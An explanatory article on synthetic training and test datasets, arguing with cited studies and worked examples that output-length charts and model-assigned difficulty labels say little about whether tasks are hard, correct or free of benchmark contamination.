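# Benchmark contamination and synthetic data: why sample length and difficulty labels are weak evidence of task quality

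## What do the length and difficulty figures on a synthetic dataset claim to show?

A synthetic dataset is a set of tasks, answers or both that a language model, rather than a person, wrote. Developers train other models on these datasets or turn them into tests. A dataset can hold a million tasks or more, too many for a prospective user to read, so people rely on summary figures such as a chart of entry lengths and a breakdown of how many tasks are labelled "easy", "medium" or "hard".

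Length is usually measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, often words or parts of words. Many current models write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. The output length of a response is its number of tokens, including the trace. A difficulty label is a category or score for how hard a task is. The label is self-assigned if the model or pipeline that produced the data also supplied the label without measuring who can solve the task. Difficulty can instead be measured with a pass rate, the share of attempts by a stated model, under stated conditions, that a checker marks correct.

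### How a synthetic dataset comes about

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the process, based on more than 1,000 controlled experiments on its separate steps. The process starts with questions. Some come from people, through forums and contests. A language model writes others from seed material, such as a textbook or a web page, or from little more than a prompt.

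A large source can contain millions of questions, so the developers filter them. They already use difficulty and answer length at this stage to choose which questions to keep. For programming, Guha and colleagues asked a small OpenAI model to judge how hard each question was and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they had a model answer each question and kept those with the longest answers.

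A model called the teacher then writes the training answers. Guha and colleagues had theirs answer each question up to sixteen times. Developers may filter the answers too, by comparing them with a reference answer, running code against test cases, or asking another model to judge them. They use the remaining questions and answers for supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model, called the student, to reproduce the given answers. They can also use the same material as a test by withholding the answers and scoring models against them.

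The traces are included because student models learn from the working. An early result comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems written by people. A six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out its solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer.

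Developers check whether a dataset worked by testing the student on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The comparison can mislead if there is a confound, something that differs along with the factor under study and could itself explain the result. For example, if the dataset with longer answers yields the better student, that student has probably also trained on more tokens in total, which might account for the whole gap. Another problem is benchmark contamination, where the training data contains test items or equivalent material and the student may simply remember the answers.

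### Long, hard, correct, useful

People often confuse four properties of a task. A task is long if it leads to a long output. It is hard if some stated group of people or models tends to fail it. It is correct if it is well posed and its answer or checker is right. It is useful for training if learning from it makes a student better at something. A task can have any one of these properties without any other, as the invented tasks below illustrate, one for each pair.

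| The task is | but not | Invented task |
|---|---|---|
| long | hard | Write the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000 in words. |
| long | correct | A rectangle has sides of 3 and 4 and a diagonal of 6. Find its area in two ways. (The diagonal would have to be 5, and a model may spend pages trying to reconcile the numbers.) |
| long | useful | Toss a fair coin 2,000 times and list the results. (Nothing in the question helps a student predict the answer.) |
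| hard | correct | How many different groups of order 64 are there? The answer key reads 276. (The true number is 267.) |
| hard | useful | Without looking it up, give the forty-first word on page 212 of a certain out-of-print novel. |
| useful | correct | A geometry problem with a sound and well-explained solution, in which the teacher miscopies 84 as 48 in the last line. |

Experimental evidence bears on the last row, which looks the least plausible. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and tried several ways of filtering out the bad ones, each time training a student model on 31,600 of the remaining answers. The student trained on answers that had passed a check by a GPT model averaged 61.4% on mathematics benchmarks. A student trained on a random half, with errors left in, averaged 64.8%, and one trained on all 63,200 averaged 65.6%. In code and science,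 too, no filter beat keeping every answer by enough to justify the loss of data.

Wrong answers may still do harm. A checking model can reject right answers, and a filter that removes whatever the teacher got wrong may also remove harder questions. But a developer cannot infer a dataset's usefulness from the correctness of its answers. Guha and colleagues define the best dataset as the one that produces the highest-performing model, whether or not its answers are true. That definition is reasonable for training data but unsuitable for a test, where a wrong answer key marks down models that get the question right.

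Two published datasets illustrate where length and difficulty figures come from, though other publishers may take more or less care.

### AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-1.4M

*1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset whose questions on mathematics, code, science and general topics come from existing open datasets. The team copied about 500,000 entries with their existing responses. For the other 900,000, they had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write new responses.

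The length figure counts the words or tokens in each entry, which the team presents as an insight into the data's complexity and scale. Most entries have fewer than 4,096 tokens, and the most common length is around 2,048. An entry can include the question, the reasoning, the final answer, a reference answer and test cases. The team doesn't specify which of these it counted, so the figure may not show output length alone. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the text, so a page of repetitive reasoning from the teacher model adds as much to the total as a page of proof.

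For the difficulty figure, the team asked a large language model, which the paper does not name, to rate every question. They told it to consider what the user wants and what knowledge the task requires, then choose one of five levels. "Medium" means that a question needs moderate reasoning, explanation or several steps, and "very hard" means that it is expert-level and needs specialist knowledge, synthesis or new ideas. The prompt contains the question but no information about who has solved or failed it. The team also told the model not to explain its ratings, so a user who doubts a label has no reasons to check. The labels are self-assigned, and how well such labels agree with measured difficulty would have to be tested.

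The ratings came out as follows:

| Label | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Very easy | 4.7% |
| Easy | 11.2% |
| Medium | 51.8% |
| Hard | 25.7% |
| Very hard | 6.5% |

About a third of a dataset that its makers present as challenging has a label of "hard" or above. Zhao and colleagues also used the labels to thin out the easy and medium questions and give more weight to demanding ones. When a team selects questions by a label and then publishes the distribution of that label, the distribution partly reflects the selection, so it can't independently confirm that the selected questions are hard.

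The length and difficulty figures don't show whether the responses are correct or whether test items were removed, so that information has to come from elsewhere in the paper. Of the entries, 38.9% have a reference answer and 21.9% have test cases. The remaining 39.2% have neither, and for these the team relied on scores from a reward model (a model trained to grade responses) and a small general-purpose model. The abstract describes "rigorous verification procedures", but the limitations section says the responses "have not been rigorously verified". The second statement seems safer to rely on for the 39.2%. The abstract also says that cleaning removed test items, but the method sections describe only a search for near-duplicates within the collected data.

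The dataset seems to have been useful. A 32-billion-parameter student model trained on it averaged 73.1% on four benchmarks, against 71.6% for DeepSeek's own student of that size. But the two models' entire training sets differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether long entries or "hard" questions contributed to the higher average.

### A small set of Claude Opus 4.6 traces

The other example is a much smaller dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, with answers by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It cost its publisher $87.20 to make. The only length figure on its card (the dataset's description page) is a total of 27.2 million tokens for questions and answers together, so readers can't work out how long the answers are.

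The publisher describes the contents as "high-difficulty math problems" from GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, together with logic puzzles. The rows in the preview, however, are school arithmetic. One asks how many hours a reader needs for 120 pages at a pace of 8 pages every 20 minutes. Another follows two children through four rounds of a skipping contest, with a different condition in each round. All hundred rows in the preview have the difficulty label "medium" and belong to a category named "simple logic and math", so the page describes the same problems as high-difficulty, medium and simple.

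Read charitably, the first description, "high-difficulty", was fair for language models of 2021, which failed most GSM8K problems. By a rough extrapolation that Cobbe and colleagues called naive, a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way would have needed 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of them. The description fits people less well, since the problems take two to eight steps and, according to Cobbe and colleagues, a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. A difficulty label is incomplete unless it says who is supposed to find the task difficult, and it can go out of date while the task stays the same.

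The card gives no origin for the "medium" label. Claude or another model may have chosen it, or the publisher may have set one value for a whole batch. A hundred identical labels in a row would fit the last possibility, but they don't establish it. Whatever its origin, the label doesn't help a user tell the reading problem from the skipping contest, because both have the same one.

The publisher recommends the data for raising small models' scores on benchmarks such as GSM8K, so it matters which GSM8K problems the data includes. *Grade School Math 8K*, the benchmark's official card, lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. The preview rows match the training problems. The first row, about a man who fills a box with jelly beans and brownies, is number 7 in the training file, counting from zero, and the later rows follow the file's order. Sixty-nine rows later, both lists have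 a problem about a garden of potatoes, cucumbers and peppers, and 23 rows after that, both have one about a pair of fish tanks.

Overlap with the GSM8K training problems breaks no rules, because Cobbe and colleagues released those problems for training. They also tried to make each problem relatively unique, so that a score on the held-out problems would be meaningful. Judging by these rows, a student model trained on this dataset would not have seen the test problems. Even so, a higher GSM8K score would mostly show that practice on one kind of exercise helps with more of the same kind. It would be weak evidence for the publisher's broader claim that such training carries over to coding or legal analysis. It also would not show that Claude's traces caused the improvement. Testing that would require training a second student model on the same questions with the original human solutions.

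A match with the test problems would have been far more serious. The student would have seen the questions with worked answers, and its score would reflect both memory and skill in unknown proportions. The preview covers only the first hundred rows, and the card does not specify which part of GSM8K or MATH supplied the others, so finding no test problems in the preview does not rule them out in the rest of the dataset. The difficulty labels don't help, because a test problem of the same sort could also have had the label "medium".

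Length and difficulty figures do have some value. When Guha and colleagues selected questions by a model's difficulty ratings or by the length of a model's answers, their student models did better than with random selection or the older text classifiers they tried. A user who sees a chart showing long entries and many "hard" tasks therefore has some reason to be encouraged. But it is doubtful that long outputs and many "hard" labels show that the tasks themselves are good.

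## What does the length of a model's output measure?

A language model writes its output one token at a time. It stops when it produces a special end marker, or when it reaches a limit that the user has set. At least six things affect how long the output is by then:

- The question. Some questions take more steps than others, and some have answers that take longer to write down.
- The teacher's habits. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, gave several models the same logic puzzles. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote 2.5 to 3.1 times as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT-5 and solved fewer puzzles.
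- The prompt. A developer can ask for a brief answer or for every step, and many models also have a setting for how much to reason.
- The token cap. Lin and Chen (2026), in *OEIS-Equiv*, let models write up to about 131,000 tokens on each of 200 proofs about computer programs. One model, GLM-5.2, reached the cap on 71 of them. Its median output was 114,000 tokens, or 87,800 if we leave out the ones that hit the cap.
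- Repetition. A model can get into a loop and write the same lines until the cap stops it.
- Failure. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by recent models at problems from an online collection of computational mathematics. The median failed attempt was about 2.5 times as long as the median successful one.

Length also varies by chance. Models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so two attempts at the same question can diverge at the first word. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small reasoning models and found that traces opening with "Okay" or "Alright" ran much longer than traces opening with "To" or "First". They then took "Okay" and "Alright" traces on GSM8K questions, changed the first word to "To", kept the next 199 tokens and let the model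 continue. In the smallest model, the average length of the rest of the trace fell from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

Coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, show similar variation. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that total spending typically varied between runs by a factor of 1.34 (one geometric standard deviation) when the task, instructions and effort setting stayed the same. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive run on a problem generally used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Both figures include what the agent reads as well as what it writes, so output length alone may vary by a different amount.

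### Teacher, question and attempt

One simple way to write down how the causes combine is:

log(length) = overall average + teacher effect + question effect + variation between attempts

The teacher effect is how much more one teacher writes than others do on the same questions. The question effect is how much more teachers write on one question than on others. The rest is variation between attempts. If the developer uses the same prompt throughout, its effect counts as part of the teacher effect. Failures and loops mostly add to the variation between attempts, but they are more common on hard questions, so they also increase the question effect there. The formula uses logarithms because the effects tend to multiply rather than add. For example, Kimi K2 wrote about 6,400 more tokens than GPT-5 on the easiest puzzles and about 41,000 more on the hardest.

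The averages that Berdoz and colleagues report, in tokens, show both effects at once:

| Puzzle level | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 4,154 | 7,695 | 10,602 | 10,257 |
| Easy for people | 10,180 | 20,633 | 29,714 | 19,033 |
| Normal for people | 17,274 | 27,038 | 43,751 | 23,104 |
| Hard for people | 19,862 | 36,787 | 61,307 | 23,609 |

Reading down a column shows the question effect, and reading across a row shows the teacher effect. The formula fits GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 fairly well, since the ratios between their output lengths stay roughly the same from row to row. It fits Qwen3 badly, because Qwen3 wrote 2.5 times as much as GPT-5 on trivial puzzles but only 1.2 times as much on hard ones. A fuller formula would need a term for how each teacher responds to each kind of question.

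Suppose a dataset's card has a histogram of output lengths centred on about 10,000 tokens. By these figures, the outputs could come from Kimi K2 on trivial puzzles or from GPT-5 on puzzles that people find easy. If one teacher model produced every output, its effect on length adds the same amount to every entry, and a reader can't subtract that amount without knowing how long other teachers' outputs would have been on the same questions.

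The width of the histogram is just as ambiguous. If every question in a dataset were equally hard but chance made the teacher's outputs range from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens, the histogram could be identical to one from a dataset where the questions vary and the teacher always writes the same amount for a given question. To separate these effects, a developer needs several attempts at each question, and the same questions put to more than one teacher. Some developers, such as Guha and colleagues, already have several attempts at each question, but once a publisher pools the answers in one chart, readers can't tell which answers belong to the same question.

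### Two relationships between length and difficulty

Take an invented easy question that a model answers correctly 90% of the time and a hard one that it answers correctly 30% of the time:

| Question | Correct | Average length when correct | Average length when wrong | Average length overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Hard | 30% | 6,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 |

The last column weights each average by how often it occurs, which gives 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 1,100 for the easy question and 0.3 × 6,000 + 0.7 × 9,000 = 8,100 for the hard one. The harder question has much longer answers on average, but among answers to the same question, the longer ones are more often wrong. Someone who prefers long outputs will therefore tend to select harder questions, but also more wrong answers to each question.

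A developer who keeps the questions with the longest average answers gets the hard question, as intended, but one who keeps the longest individual answers can end up with wrong answers. If the model attempts each of the two questions ten times and every answer has exactly the average length for its kind, the seven longest of the twenty answers are the seven wrong answers to the hard question.

Pooling also exaggerates the link between length and error. Across all twenty attempts, correct answers average 2,250 tokens and wrong ones 8,125, a ratio of 3.6. The ratio is only 2 for the easy question and 1.5 for the hard one. The pooled ratio is higher because most of the wrong answers come from the hard question. Holmes and Schmitt's factor of 2.5 also comes from pooling attempts at many problems, so it probably overstates how much longer a failure is than a success on the same problem.

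Real models show much the same pattern. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four large reasoning models answer 90 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions, twenty times each. They sorted the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. On the mathematics problems, the models wrote up to 2.9 times as many tokens for the hardest third as for the easiest. Within each third, wrong answers were longer than correct ones. For a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, correct answers averaged 5,300 tokens in the easiest third and 12,400 in the hardest, while wrong answers averaged 11,100 and 16,800.

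Each third still contains many different questions, so comparing answers to the same question is a better test. Hassid and colleagues compared the shortest, the longest and a random one of the twenty answers to each question. Averaged over the three mathematics benchmarks, Nemotron's shortest answers were right 63.4% of the time, its random ones 47.7% and its longest 28.9%. The order was the same for the other three models. The hardest third of the science questions was an exception, with three of the models writing slightly more when they were right than when they were wrong, and the fourth writing the same amount.

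None of this proves that extra length causes errors. A model that has taken a wrong approach may keep writing because it hasn't found an answer that passes its checks. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of approach. On the mathematics problems, Nemotron averaged 106 of them per correct trace and 269 per wrong one. Berdoz and colleagues split traces into individual claims and found that longer traces contained proportionally more checking around the solution.

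The shortest answer is not always the best either. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two 1.5-billion-parameter models answer each question in GSM8K and MATH ten times, then ranked each model's answers by length. In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy peaked at the second- or fourth-shortest answer and then declined, while in the other the shortest answer was the most accurate.

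### The maze experiment

These studies define difficulty by how often a model fails, so they don't show whether output length increases with the amount of work a problem requires. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, set up an experiment in which that amount is known exactly.

The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A*, a standard search algorithm, solves it by keeping a list of cells to explore. At each step it takes the cell *n* with the lowest value of *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*), where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The team's version of A* prints a record each time it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one. The printout's length is proportional to the number of operations, which the team used to measure difficulty.

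Palod and colleagues generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and ran A* on each. They then trained a model with about 380 million parameters to write the A* trace followed by the path. The model started from random weights and had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, so everything it learned came from these mazes. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, it found a valid path 80% of the time.

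The team also gave the model 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, which should be the easiest problems. It solved five. Its trace lengths had very little relation to the true lengths, and on some of the easiest grids it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

The model was then tested on 1,000 mazes from each of several other generators. The companion paper *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlations between the length of the model's trace and that of the A* trace. On new Wilson mazes, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was only 0.40, perhaps because a few traces ran far too long. On mazes with randomly scattered walls, in the style of the earlier Searchformer project, both correlations were 0.02. Trace length therefore ranked problems by their true size almost perfectly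 on the familiar Wilson mazes, but had almost no relation to size on these unfamiliar ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model approximately recalled its training data and did not adapt its computation to the problem. Another result in the companion paper supports this conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a second model on the same mazes but paired each maze with the trace of a different maze. The second model solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, slightly more than the model trained on the correct traces. Its traces helped even though they had no connection with the mazes, so their length could hardly measure a maze's difficulty.

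But the original model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes. The link between length and difficulty disappeared where the model could no longer do the task, and it might hold in a model that can solve unfamiliar problems. The evidence on this is limited. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on Searchformer-style mazes, and it solved between 20% and 62% of the mazes of each type. With all types pooled, its trace lengths were weakly correlated with the true ones, with a rank correlation of 0.51 and a Pearson correlation of 0.20.

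The maze experiment shows that a trained model's output length can follow difficulty on familiar problems and stop doing so on others. Finding out how often this happens in large models would require studying them directly, because the 380-million-parameter maze solver differs from them in nearly every respect. It learned one algorithm from one kind of maze, with no ordinary text and no reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers). A large model has seen so many kinds of problems that few questions are as unfamiliar to it as an open grid was to the maze solver. Still, a student model that learns from a teacher's traces also learns by imitation, so its output length could stop following difficulty in the same way, on a smaller scale.

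### Do harder questions get longer outputs from large models?

On average, models write longer outputs for harder tasks. In the puzzle results above, GPT-5's outputs grew from 4,154 to 19,862 tokens between the trivial and the hard level, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. Part of that growth may have little to do with reasoning, because harder puzzles often have bigger grids, which take more tokens to fill in.

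Holmes and Schmitt avoid this problem because every Project Euler answer is a single number. They measured difficulty by the solving times of the five fastest people and effort by the tokens a model used per correct answer, counting its failed attempts. They fitted a power law, tokens = *a* × (human time)<sup>*b*</sup>, to problems that each model solved at least half the time. For GPT-5.4, *b* was 0.644, so a problem that takes people twice as long takes the model about 56% more tokens. The fit accounted for 54% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), so the two are related, but the number of tokens used on a single problem is a poor guide to how long people need for it. Because the measure includes failures, some of the increase in tokens on harder problems comes from additional attempts rather than longer ones.

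A model's training also affects whether it writes more on harder tasks. *m2sv* (2026) tested models on matching street photographs to maps and measured difficulty by how long people took to respond. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces for harder examples. A small Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task wrote traces of nearly constant length, although the fine-tuning made it more accurate. If a developer used that model as a teacher, its output lengths would contain almost no information about difficulty.

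Difficulty also has several dimensions, and length may follow only some of them. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, used ten kinds of task that can be described as a machine moving between a fixed set of states. They varied the number of steps and the number of states separately, then found the output length at which each model was most accurate. This best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of states. In a task that involves tracking swaps of objects, for example, the best length increases with the number of swaps but hardly changes with the number of objects.

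Lin and Chen's proof tasks show that a model's output can be far longer than the solution. Each task asks for a proof that two programs always give the same result, and standard automated tools can prove 21 of the 200 in one line. On those 21, three general-purpose models wrote a median of 36,700 to 71,000 tokens, and none of them hit the cap. On 13 of the 21, every model in the study failed, including three built specially for proofs. The models wrote less on these tasks than on the full set, where the medians were 60,800 to 114,000, so length still tracked difficulty to some extent. A task with a one-line proof can also be hard, because the model has to find a line that works. But a user who saw 50,000 tokens of reasoning would be wrong to infer that the task needed that many.

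Output length is associated with difficulty strongly enough that it can distort research on difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) examined how models' internal states change as they work on problems of varying difficulty, and treated output length as a confound. On competitive programming problems, the raw correlation between difficulty and the directness of the models' internal path was negative. After correction for length, it became positive in all six reasoning models.

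### Overthinking and underthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" for needlessly long outputs on easy questions and "underthinking" for outputs that stop too early on hard ones. Both weaken the link between length and difficulty, and underthinking can reverse it.

Su and colleagues looked for these patterns by comparing their two models. They called a question easy for a model if all ten of its answers were right and hard if all ten were wrong. The model R1-Preview averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that were easy for both models and 2,833 on those that were easy only for R1-Preview. The second group is presumably somewhat harder, so length rose with difficulty, as one would hope.

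The pattern did not hold among hard questions. The other model, R1-Distill, averaged 7,387 tokens on MATH questions that it never solved but R1-Preview sometimes did. It averaged 6,500 tokens on questions that neither model ever solved, which are presumably harder still. The team capped outputs at about 8,000 tokens, so the averages without a cap are unknown, but a fair number of outputs on the hardest questions must have ended well before the cap.

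Newer and much larger models sometimes do the same. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted problems into four levels of difficulty, from 0 to 3. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens at level 0 and 73,900 at level 3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 31,300 to 19,900. The models also changed strategy more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, and the paper's simplest explanation is that they abandoned each approach sooner. Kimi K2.6, however, wrote somewhat more at level 3 than at level 0, averaged over all its attempts. For models that write less on harder problems, a chart of output lengths would make the hardest problems look easier than the rest.

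He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and 500 MATH problems. They grouped questions by pass rate (itself an imperfect measure) and compared each answer's length with the lengths of correct answers to the same question. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest for answers near the average length of a correct answer and lower for shorter or longer ones. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easier questions and low at any length on harder ones.

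This is partly inevitable, because if a model solves a question 98% of the time, no property of its answers can make much difference to accuracy. The finding is still useful because it limits what anyone can infer from an unusually long or short answer. In the worked example, the hard question's pass rate of 30% is inside the sensitive range, while the easy question's 90% is outside it. For questions that the teacher nearly always solves or nearly always fails, length adds almost nothing to what the pass rate already shows.

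### The longest outputs

He et al. also trained Qwen3 models with a reward for longer outputs. The outputs got longer, but later in training the extra length tended to come with more repetition of the same steps. The team saw no sign of deeper reasoning to match.

Models also repeat themselves without any such reward. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) describes a dataset of two million responses by DeepSeek-R1 to problems in mathematics, coding and science. The company limited each response to 12,000 tokens. Fewer than 5% of responses reached the limit, and most of those were wrong, because the model tended to fall into repetitive patterns. These were the longest responses in the raw data, so a reader judging by length might take them for the deepest reasoning on the hardest problems.

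Prime Intellect released both the raw responses and a subset of about 900,000 that had passed its checks. The subset should contain few of the repetitive failures, so a chart of response lengths could look quite different depending on which version the publisher plots.

How to interpret the cap depends on the teacher and the questions. Hassid and colleagues tested a later version of the same model, R1-0528, on competition mathematics. It solved the easiest third of the problems on every attempt, with traces that averaged 13,000 tokens. A cap of 12,000 would have cut off many of those correct answers, and most responses at the limit would then have been good reasoning left unfinished.

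## How accurate are difficulty labels that a model assigns?

A generated task can get a label such as "hard" in at least three ways, each of which draws on different information.

A developer may ask a model for a hard task and label the result "hard". The label records what the developer asked for, so it is accurate only if the model can tell what makes such tasks hard and succeeds in writing one.

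A developer may instead show a model the finished task and ask for a rating, as Zhao and colleagues did with their five levels. The rating can at least reflect the task itself, but the text often doesn't show who will attempt the task or where they will go wrong. A one-line question about whole numbers may look easier than a routine exercise full of graduate-level vocabulary but take years to solve. A model that has to reply with a single word, without trying the problem, can base its rating on little beyond the topic, length and wording.

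The label can also come from settings that control the task, such as the size of a maze or the number of orders an agent has to fill. The developer then knows exactly how "easy" and "hard" tasks differ, but has to test a given model to find out whether the "hard" ones are harder for it.

An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, tested labels that record the difficulty requested of the model. They had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write multiple-choice questions for two data science courses, in sets of two easy, two medium and two hard. Students answered 311 of the questions in class, with about 25 answers per question. The rank correlation between a question's label and the share of students who got it wrong was 0.06, which is close to no relation.

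Questions with harder labels did have longer wording and longer answer options, and more of them contained a digit. The labels also correlated at 0.90 with another tag that the models wrote at the same time, which placed each question on a scale from recalling facts to analysing them. That tag predicted the students' results no better than the label did. The students made no errors on about 70% of the questions, which left little variation for any label to predict and means that most of the "hard" questions were probably easy for them.

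### The LeetCode experiment

In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) obtained both a request label and a rating from the same model. They used LeetCode, a programming practice site that labels its problems Easy, Medium or Hard.

They began with 1,825 existing problems and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose the label that best fitted the experience of an upper-intermediate competitive programmer. They showed it only each problem's description, after removing or paraphrasing numeric details such as the largest allowed input. GPT-4o gave one label per problem without writing out any reasoning.

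For comparison, the team trained a LightGBM classifier, which combines many decision trees, on LeetCode's own labels. The classifier received the numeric details, including each problem's acceptance rate (the share of submitted solutions that pass), and word frequencies from the descriptions.

The classifier matched LeetCode's difficulty label 86% of the time, while GPT-4o matched it only 37.75% of the time. Of the 1,825 problems, 385 were Hard and 1,440 were Easy or Medium, so the more common of those two labels covers at least 720 problems. Giving every problem that label would have matched LeetCode's at least 39% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did.

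The team then had GPT-4o write 385 new Hard problems, based on 21 real ones. Each new problem had to keep the algorithmic core of the original and have large inputs and tight limits. The team removed any remarks about difficulty and asked GPT-4o to rate the new problems.

| Problems | Rated Easy | Rated Medium | Rated Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 that LeetCode labels Hard | 321 | 43 | 21 |
| 385 that GPT-4o wrote to be Hard | 0 | 384 | 1 |

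For 384 of the generated problems, the requested difficulty and the rating disagree, so at least one of the two is wrong in each case. It is unclear which, because the experiment did not measure how often people or models solve the new problems. GPT-4o may have written medium problems and then rated them correctly. But a user given these as a dataset of 385 hard problems would have had little reason to believe they were hard. The ratings would not have helped the user sort the problems either, because nearly all the ratings were the same.

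The classifier's 86% is a poor benchmark for rating difficulty from text alone, because its inputs included acceptance rates, which record how people fared and so partly measure difficulty. The classifier had also learned LeetCode's conventions from labelled examples, while GPT-4o had not. The missing input limits matter too, because a problem that a program can solve by trying every possibility for 20 numbers may need a more efficient algorithm for a million. Developers rating generated problems would normally include those limits, so GPT-4o might do better in practice than it did here.

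### Do newer models give better ratings?

Tests of 2026 models on exam questions show some improvement, but the tendency to underestimate difficulty remains.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a college admission test of reading and writing, each with a known level of easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa:

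κ = 1 − (Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>* *O<sub>ij</sub>*) / (Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>* *E<sub>ij</sub>*), where *w<sub>ij</sub>* = (*i* − *j*)² / (*K* − 1)²

Here *O<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of questions with true level *i* and predicted level *j*, *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the number we would expect if true and predicted levels were unrelated, and *K* is the number of levels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. With three levels, the penalty for calling a hard question easy is four times the penalty for calling it medium.

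The best language model was GPT-4.1, with a kappa of 0.578 when its sampling was set to be as predictable as possible. A much smaller model that the team trained on labelled questions reached 0.625. With default settings, GPT-4.1 also did better than the newer GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which recognised easy questions fairly well but did extremely badly on hard ones. Wang and colleagues warn that as models become more capable, they may treat most questions as easy.

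A more favourable result comes from Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* They had twelve models rate questions from two American licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. The models placed each question on a scale from 0 to 100 according to how hard it would be for examinees compared with other questions. The team then compared the ratings with real exam results, and calculated kappa after dividing the scale into five equal bands. Three of the stronger models did as follows:

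| Model | Exam | Rank correlation | Kappa | Highest rating given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | USMLE | 0.443 | 0.196 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | PANCE | 0.488 | 0.162 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | USMLE | 0.385 | 0.239 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | PANCE | 0.453 | 0.229 | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | USMLE | 0.394 | 0.107 | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | PANCE | 0.421 | 0.055 | 58 |

The winning system in a 2024 competition on USMLE questions had a rank correlation of about 0.25, so current models rank questions by difficulty noticeably better than earlier systems, and without special training. Their ratings would still make poor labels, because none of the five commercial models placed any USMLE questions in the hardest band, where 41 of the 201 belonged. On the PANCE, GPT-5.6 Sol put nothing in the top two bands, which should have held 63 of the 158 questions, so a chart of its ratings would make a licensing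 exam look mostly easy.

Xiong and colleagues also tried to improve the ratings by showing Claude Opus 5 several hundred other questions with their measured difficulty and having it write guidelines for judging new ones. The guidelines mostly led the models to use more of the scale. Opus 5's kappa rose to 0.326 on the USMLE and 0.245 on the PANCE, but its rank correlations fell very slightly, and those of the other four commercial models fell further.

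The content of the questions helps explain why their difficulty is so hard to rate from the text alone. After seeing the real results, Opus 5 did not count question length, the number of options or the presence of images among the main sources of difficulty. In one of the harder PANCE questions, a woman wants a copper contraceptive coil, and examinees must identify which condition in her history rules it out. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. The reasoning is short, but the question is hard because courses rarely teach this fact and the other conditions look more alarming. The wording does not show how many examinees know the fact.

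A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge how difficult it is. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026), a paper on programming exams, treats solving a problem and estimating how hard students find it as separate abilities. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) provides some support for this distinction. Open models were poor at judging the difficulty of school mathematics questions when asked directly. Their predictions improved when they simulated a class of students of varying ability and the researchers calculated difficulty from the simulated answers. Gemma models gave better predictions than Llama and Qwen models, which are stronger at mathematics.

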